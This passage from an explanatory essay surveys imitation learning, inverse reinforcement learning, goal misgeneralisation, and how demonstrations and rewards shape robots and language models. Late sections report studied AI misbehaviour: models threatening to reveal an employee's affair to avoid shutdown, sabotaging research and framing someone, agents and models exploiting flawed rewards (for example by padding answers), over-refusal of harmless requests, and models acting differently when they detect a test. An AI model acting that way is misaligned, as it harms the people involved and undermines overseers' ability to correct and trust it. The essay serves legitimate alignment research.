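A clone can also fail by learning to respond to a different cue from the one the expert used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a clone that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so it never starts braking. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

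De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the screen. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations better than the ordinary clone but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues in which one clone saw the car's recent path and another didn't. The clone that saw the path predicted the expert better, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed human intervention more than twice as often (2.94 times against 1.30). Accurate predictions on unseen demonstrations are therefore weak evidence that a clone will perform well.

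The proposed remedy is to train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by trying the resulting policies or asking the expert about cases where the policies disagree. This requires asking the expert far fewer questions than DAgger does, but the learner still needs information beyond the recordings.

More recent robots have the same fault. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's position and ignore spoken or written instructions. Researchers have fixed individual cases, but nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

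Learning a reward doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learners inferred rewards from people's comparisons. Even with many comparisons, the learned rewards depended on features that were only correlated with good behaviour.

### What a reward adds in practice

The main promise of IRL is that learned rewards carry over to new circumstances. Justin Fu and colleagues tested this with adversarial IRL. In one test, they moved the gap in a maze wall to the other side. In another, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, so it needed a new way of walking. In the maze, an agent retrained on the learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. With the damaged robot, it did well below the agent trained on the true reward, but much better than a policy copied from the original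 robot. Gammelli and colleagues add that a learned reward could carry over between different kinds of robot.

Google Maps relies on a more modest kind of transfer, in which the roads stay the same but each user has a different destination. For a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, a table of rewards needs 3,000 numbers, while a table of policies needs 3 million because the correct turn depends on the destination.

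Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google applied IRL to a network of 200 million road segments in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing. Their largest model had 360 million parameters and took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor to train, with the work spread over many machines. Rawat and Rust wrote in August 2026 that this was still the largest published application of IRL.

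*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, meaning the relative increase in how often the suggested route exactly matched the route someone took. For driving, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide, while the average overlap between the suggested and actual routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. The 24% figure is for scooters and other two-wheelers in nine test cities only, where exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

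The baseline was journey time plus penalties that engineers hand-tuned for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The driving results from the nine cities show where the improvement came from.

| How the system scores routes | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Predicted journey time | 40.3% |
| Journey time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned reward, linear in the road's features | 45.5% |
| Learned reward, neural network | 46.3% |
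| Neural network plus a separate number for every road segment | 50.3% |

About half the improvement over hand-tuning depended on the separate numbers, which often correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the old system avoided a road because it had a gate. Drivers used the road anyway because the gate was almost never closed, and the new system learned to send them that way. This correction is useful, but it is a fact about the gate rather than about what drivers want, and it wouldn't help with a newly built road.

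The test is also limited because the trips came from people using Google's navigation, many of whom were presumably following its suggestions already. That would make it harder for a new system to beat the old one, and a match would be weaker evidence of what people prefer. The study supports learned rewards over hand-written ones, but it didn't compare learned rewards with cloning. Barnes and colleagues avoided learning a policy because the system would have to run it at every step of every requested route. With a reward, the system can score each road segment in advance and use a fast search to find the best route.

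### Doing better than the demonstrator

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that imitation isn't generally meant to outperform the expert. A learner that works out what the expert was trying to do might do so. Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng did this with a model helicopter. They recorded an expert pilot attempting flips, rolls and other stunts several times. Each attempt went wrong in a different place, so the researchers treated the attempts as noisy versions of one intended flight path, estimated that path, and built a controller to follow it. The helicopter flew the stunts as well as the pilot, and often better. Much of the improvement came from inferring the intended path, which is a narrower task than inferring a reward from scratch.

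The T-REX method learns a reward from poor demonstrations, given only a ranking of them. Suppose a simulated animal runs at speeds of 1, 2 and 3 in three recordings, and someone ranks the faster runs higher. A reward that increases with speed fits the ranking, and an agent trained on it may learn to run at a speed of 5. Cloning the best recording would give a speed of about 3, and matching the average of all three, as some IRL methods do, would give 2.

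*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) tested T-REX on three simulated locomotion tasks. In two of them, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the agents did significantly better than their demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality. However, T-REX had more information than the methods it was compared with. The cloning method was trained on only the best demonstration, and the adversarial method GAIL was trained on all of them without the ranking. T-REX used the ranking to learn what counted as better, so the experiment doesn't show that unranked demonstrations are enough to outperform the demonstrator.

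### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Most robot learning still starts with cloning, which Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) call the workhorse of the field in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*. They observe that researchers collect more demonstrations and train a more flexible model on them, both for small policies trained on one task and for large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements.

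Jain and colleagues compared this recipe with SAILOR, their system that also learns a reward. SAILOR starts with a cloned diffusion policy that proposes the next eight actions. It then tests small changes to this plan in a learned model of the environment. A learned reward scores the predicted results by how closely they resemble the expert's. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again.

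On all 12 simulated tasks tested, such as opening a door and hanging up a tool, SAILOR outperformed a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. On the tasks where the diffusion policy was given five to ten times as many demonstrations, its performance levelled off after about 100, and it still trailed SAILOR with 200.

This is good evidence that more demonstrations can't always replace practice. It is weaker evidence that learning a reward helps, because SAILOR practised in the environment and the cloned policy didn't. An IRL method without a model of the environment couldn't match SAILOR even with five times as much practice, so the learned model was essential too. The tasks were all simulated, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences.

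On real robots, researchers increasingly clone the demonstrated behaviour first, then use rewards to improve the result. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) says that cloning has brought significant progress in handling objects but depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve the robot's performance further if somebody can supply a reward.

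That reward often comes from a model that watches the robot and estimates how much of the task is done. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, distinguish this from IRL because the model scores progress directly. They collected 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours, of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with labels for the stages of each task and for mistakes such as dropping an object. The target score falls during a mistake and rises as the robot recovers. A model trained on these labels tracked progress more accurately than the previous best method. The labels remove some of the ambiguity of IRL, but someone has to decide what counts as progress.

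### Pushing a learned reward too far

In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with people's comparisons of short clips to train agents on nine Atari games. Agents trained on the learned reward beat an imitation baseline in seven of the games. But when the researchers froze a learned reward and trained a new agent on it, the agent sometimes got a high learned reward and a poor score in the game, as happened with the agent that stopped at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent that searches hard for high rewards is likely to find the places where a learned reward is wrong.

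People can correct such mistakes if they keep judging the agent's new behaviour and the reward keeps changing in response. SAILOR does something similar without people, by repeatedly retraining its reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from its own. When Jain and colleagues let it consider eight times as many plans as it had during training, its performance didn't fall. This is encouraging, but SAILOR only makes small changes to a cloned plan, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' new agents could look for high rewards anywhere in the game.

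The progress scores used for robots have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that some models learn progress from the time elapsed in a recording, so their scores may rise as a robot spends time on a task, even if it gets no closer to finishing. Scores from general vision-language models can also miss small but important changes. A robot trained to maximise either kind of score might learn to exploit these errors.

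### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal. If two goals earn the same reward in training, the agent may learn either. It may then pursue the wrong one competently in a new situation, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes. Each agent got a reward of 1 for reaching an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, often new ones, and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 possible pairs, 100 times each.

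An agent trained to reach a red cross might have learned to go for crosses, red things, or objects in general. Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross was the shape they favoured most. The choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young used the Boltzmann model to give each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

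Earlier goals also persisted. An agent first trained to reach one object was still drawn to that object's features after training on a different one. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent that already likes red will go to a red ring anyway, so the reward does little to teach it to value rings. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences. Brown and Young built a simple model of this process that uses a few numbers to represent how much an agent values each feature, and it predicted the agents' choices well.

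In one sense, the agents made no mistake. When the maze held only one object, going for crosses and going for red crosses earned the same reward, so the reward didn't determine what to do when those goals required different actions. This is the ambiguity of IRL in reverse, because here the agent can't tell which goal explains its rewards. More varied training would help, but a designer would have to know which features that appear together in training might appear separately later.

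The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued more generally that reward is not what a trained agent aims at. On this view, a reward strengthens whatever led the agent to act as it did. If a robot gets a reward each time it picks up litter, training strengthens its tendency to notice litter and go towards it. The robot can therefore get a lot of reward without trying to maximise it, or even having any idea of what reward is.

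Defenders of the usual language of reinforcement learning reply that designers choose the reward and the training algorithm finds policies that score well on it. Researchers would replace an algorithm that didn't do this, so the defenders think it makes sense to call maximising reward the agent's job, whatever happens inside the agent. They add that "reward" sometimes just means the things an animal values, such as food, and an animal can try to get more of those.

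Both sides can be right, because one describes what training selects for and the other describes what the resulting agent pursues. These match as long as the agent stays in situations like those in training. In Brown and Young's mazes they differed in the way Turner would expect, since the agents went after shapes and colours. But these agents saw only pictures of a maze and had no way to know that a reward existed, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that understands its own training would come to pursue the reward itself.

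## What do demonstrations teach language models?

Brown and Young's agents learned from a reward without demonstrations, whereas language models start with no reward and far more demonstrations than any robot has had. This makes language models the largest test so far of whether examples can convey a purpose.

### Where the demonstrations come in

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is that text with the token added to the end.

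In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of human text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats this as behaviour cloning. The demonstrators are all the people whose writing is in the collection. Their purposes varied widely, so the model learns to continue both scam emails and thank-you letters.

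The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. People can write the answers, but in several of the experiments below, another language model wrote them.

Language models are trained with rewards only after they have been fine-tuned on demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to give answers that this network scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the fine-tuned model. In mathematics and programming, a checker can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running tests. In both cases, a reward can only reinforce answers that the model already gives some of the time, and the demonstrations largely determine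 which answers those are.

### Log-probabilities as rewards

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that fine-tuning on demonstrations is already a form of IRL. They start from the maximum causal entropy formula, in which the logarithm of an action's probability is Q(s, a) − V(s). Without discounting, Q(s, a) is the reward for the token plus the value of the longer text s′. Substituting this gives

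log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The last two terms have exactly the form of potential shaping, with V as the potential, so the log-probability of each token is a shaped version of some reward. Li and colleagues also prove that maximizing the probability of the demonstrations is the same problem as inverse soft Q-learning, an existing IRL method, when that method doesn't favor any reward over another.

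Suppose a fine-tuned model helps with a request 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. Over a whole answer, the V terms cancel except for one that depends only on the request. The implied reward for helping must therefore be about 1.4 higher than for refusing, since log(80/20) is about 1.4. The log-probabilities don't show which words of the answer account for the difference. This kind of ambiguity caused trouble when the nurse's bus route changed. It matters less for plain text, because adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text, but it matters again when the model runs commands on a computer, because the result depends on the machine.

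A more serious problem is the argument's assumption that demonstrators choose answers in proportion to exp(reward). This produces the same reward as Rawat and Rust's log-frequency construction, which fits any behaviour, including mistakes. If most demonstrators make the same mistake in a sum, the wrong answer gets a higher reward than the right one. A learner that maximises this reward plus entropy ends up identical to the clone it started from. The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't show that a fine-tuned model has learned anything about people's purposes that a clone hasn't.

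Wulfmeier and colleagues measured how well the implied reward predicts answer quality. They summed it over model-written answers and compared the totals with standard scores for summarising, translation and school mathematics. For plain fine-tuning, the rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, so the implied reward was almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

Maximising the summed log-probability without the entropy term tends to make a model worse. A log-probability is never above zero, so extra tokens lower the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 50% each add up to −6.9, while two add up to −1.4, so the learner drifts towards short answers. Li and colleagues trained four models this way. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they scored below 50% against the fine-tuned models each had started from, and as low as 40%.

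Their remedy is to subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

reward = log π(final model) − log π(halfway copy).

A token gets a reward if it became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning. In one example problem, a worker does five hours of overtime at 1.2 times the regular rate of $10 an hour. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the wrong digit got a low reward and most other tokens kept about the same reward.

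They fine-tuned the four models on 100,000 prompts with answers, then trained them further on this reward with the same prompts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to those of the fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons. Demonstrations therefore contain useful information that plain fine-tuning doesn't extract. But the information came from how the model changed during training, since the log-probabilities alone had made the model worse. GPT-4o's preferences may also differ from people's.

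### Learning an explicit reward

The method that Wulfmeier and colleagues proposed in 2024 adds a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss:

loss = −log π(a|s) + λ[V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′)]².

The expression in square brackets is the implied reward for a token, so the penalty favours explanations with small rewards. The penalty also ties each token to the value of what comes after it. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

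They tested this on two families of Google models, T5 and PaLM 2. The method improved performance slightly and the variety of answers more. When they mixed in some of the model's own output during training, the correlation between reward and quality rose to 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. But the scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a reference text, so a reward can correlate with them by being higher for answers that look like the demonstrations. Mathematics is scored only on the final number, so resemblance helps much less there.

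Letting the model practise on its own output barely improved its accuracy in mathematics. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model cannot take back a token. A driving model trained by imitation, by contrast, can learn to steer back when it drifts towards the kerb. Newer language models that reason at length before answering can correct mistakes later in their reasoning, so they may gain more from practice.

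In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) learned a separate reward from GPT-4's answers and used it to improve two much smaller models. They trained a classifier to distinguish a small model's answers before fine-tuning from its answers afterwards, and used the classifier's output as the reward. GAIL also uses a classifier's output as the reward, but its approach would compare the small model's answers with GPT-4's, and the classifier might learn to recognise phrases that GPT-4 often uses. Differences in style should play a smaller part when both sets of answers come from the same model.

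The small model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the learned reward picked one. GPT-4 judged the results on two tasks, avoiding harm and being helpful.

| Compared with | Task | Learned reward wins | Learned reward loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model | avoiding harm | 68% | 18% |
| The fine-tuned model | being helpful | 93% | 3% |
| A reward learned from human comparisons | avoiding harm | 42% | 23% |
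| A reward learned from human comparisons | being helpful | 32% | 38% |

The comparisons in the first two rows favor the method, because it could choose among several answers and the fine-tuned model could not. The last two rows are fairer, since both rewards had the same choice of answers, and they suggest that a reward learned from demonstrations can compete with one learned from comparisons. However, GPT-4 was both the demonstrator and the judge, so a reward for sounding like GPT-4 might also have done well.

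Developers might want a separate reward even if it doesn't improve the model immediately. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for each token from expert solutions to reasoning problems, and points out that developers can combine this reward with others to teach a model new abilities.

### Reconstructing a model's training reward

A language model can also be the demonstrator. Researchers train it on a reward they know, try to infer that reward from its answers, and check the result, which they can't do with people.

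The standard RLHF objective has a known solution:

π_after(answer) ∝ π_before(answer) × exp(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose that training raises the share of refusals for some prompt from 10% to 40% and lowers the share of helpful answers from 90% to 60%. The odds of refusing have gone up by a factor of six, so the reward for refusing must be higher by β × log 6, or about 1.8β. As with noisy demonstrators, not knowing β hides only the scale of the reward.

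In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a network five answers to each prompt, four from before RLHF and one from after, and trained it to give the highest score to the one from after. They tested this method on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after training the model on each of five known rewards. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones and agreed with them on which of two answers was better 84% to 88% of the time.

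They then trained the original model on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the model they were imitating 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. For a clone of the same model, the figure was only 38.5%. But direct preference optimisation, which learns from the before and after answers without a separate reward, reached 49.6%. Most of the advantage over cloning therefore seems to come from having bad answers to compare with the good ones.

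The separate reward is more useful for auditing. Beigi and colleagues broke it into features and looked for those unusually active in known cases of reward hacking, such as padding an answer to make it longer. In a model that refused too often, penalising these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the problem, so it is unlikely to find a kind of hacking that nobody has thought of.

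Good performance doesn't prove that a reconstructed reward is correct. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language and then inferred the reward. Their reconstructions correctly classified 84% and 89% of test sentences as toxic or harmless, and new models trained on them were about as free of toxicity as the originals. But a single run produced eight rewards that classified sentences about equally well, even though some mainly punished toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits them, but it also makes it harder for an auditor to determine what a model learned from.

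Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving extra weight to pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. A model trained on the resulting reward produced toxic text 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. But the version that classified sentences best was further from the true reward (a distance of 0.82) than standard IRL was (0.71). The paper's text describes this version as the closest, which contradicts its own table. Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of possible rewards. A smaller set isn't necessarily more accurate, because the trained model sometimes gives a worse answer than the original model did, and requiring the reward to rank that answer higher can exclude the true reward.

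All these reconstructions had an advantage over IRL on people. The researchers knew roughly how training turns rewards into behaviour, and they could compare the model with a copy from before it was trained on the reward, whereas nobody has a copy of a person from before they acquired a purpose.

### Examples with and without reasons

Developers care most about what a model does in situations that no example covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one test, a model handling a fictional company's email learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In other tests, models had a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

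The researchers wrote thousands of similar situations, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They compared this dataset with several others.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of data, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
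| More data with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows come close to the comparison missing from Bell and colleagues' study of people's written reasons. In both sets of responses, the model behaved well in the same kind of situation, but only one set explained why. To produce that set, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about ethics, then deleted the instructions before training. The responses may have improved in other ways too, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference.

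The difference makes sense if we think of a demonstration as evidence about a purpose. Declining to blackmail someone could come from respect for that person, fear of getting caught, or a habit of being careful around emails about shutdowns. These causes would lead to different behaviour in other situations, and an explanation helps rule some of them out.

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of a broader range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on test-like cases and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

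Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning. But the advice data were also example conversations, so the experiment shows that some examples teach much more than others. It doesn't compare examples with reasons. The quality of the examples also mattered. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave and tries to explain why. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

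The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. The stories are a kind of demonstration, but unlike a record of actions, they can describe what a character is thinking. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

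More varied training also helped. In one experiment, the team added tool descriptions and more complex background instructions to some reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests. The tools were never needed and the users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved slightly faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests than it did with the simple tasks alone.

Kutasov and colleagues call these methods only part of the solution. They don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its later training encouraged that. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations that their tests and audits don't cover.

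Better behaviour in new situations is good evidence that training taught a model more than a list of actions. It is weaker evidence about which purpose the model acquired, because a model can learn to imitate written reasons too. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that no finite set of behavioural tests can uniquely identify a model's underlying aims if the model may act differently when it detects a test.

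Researchers could still find out whether the content of the reasons matters by training two models on the same refusals to blackmail, one with explanations about harm to the victim and the other with explanations about company rules. They could then test both in cases where the rules permit something harmful. If only the first model refused, the explanations would have taught it something that the refusals alone did not. If the two behaved alike, the gains in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments might come more from careful writing than from the particular reasons.
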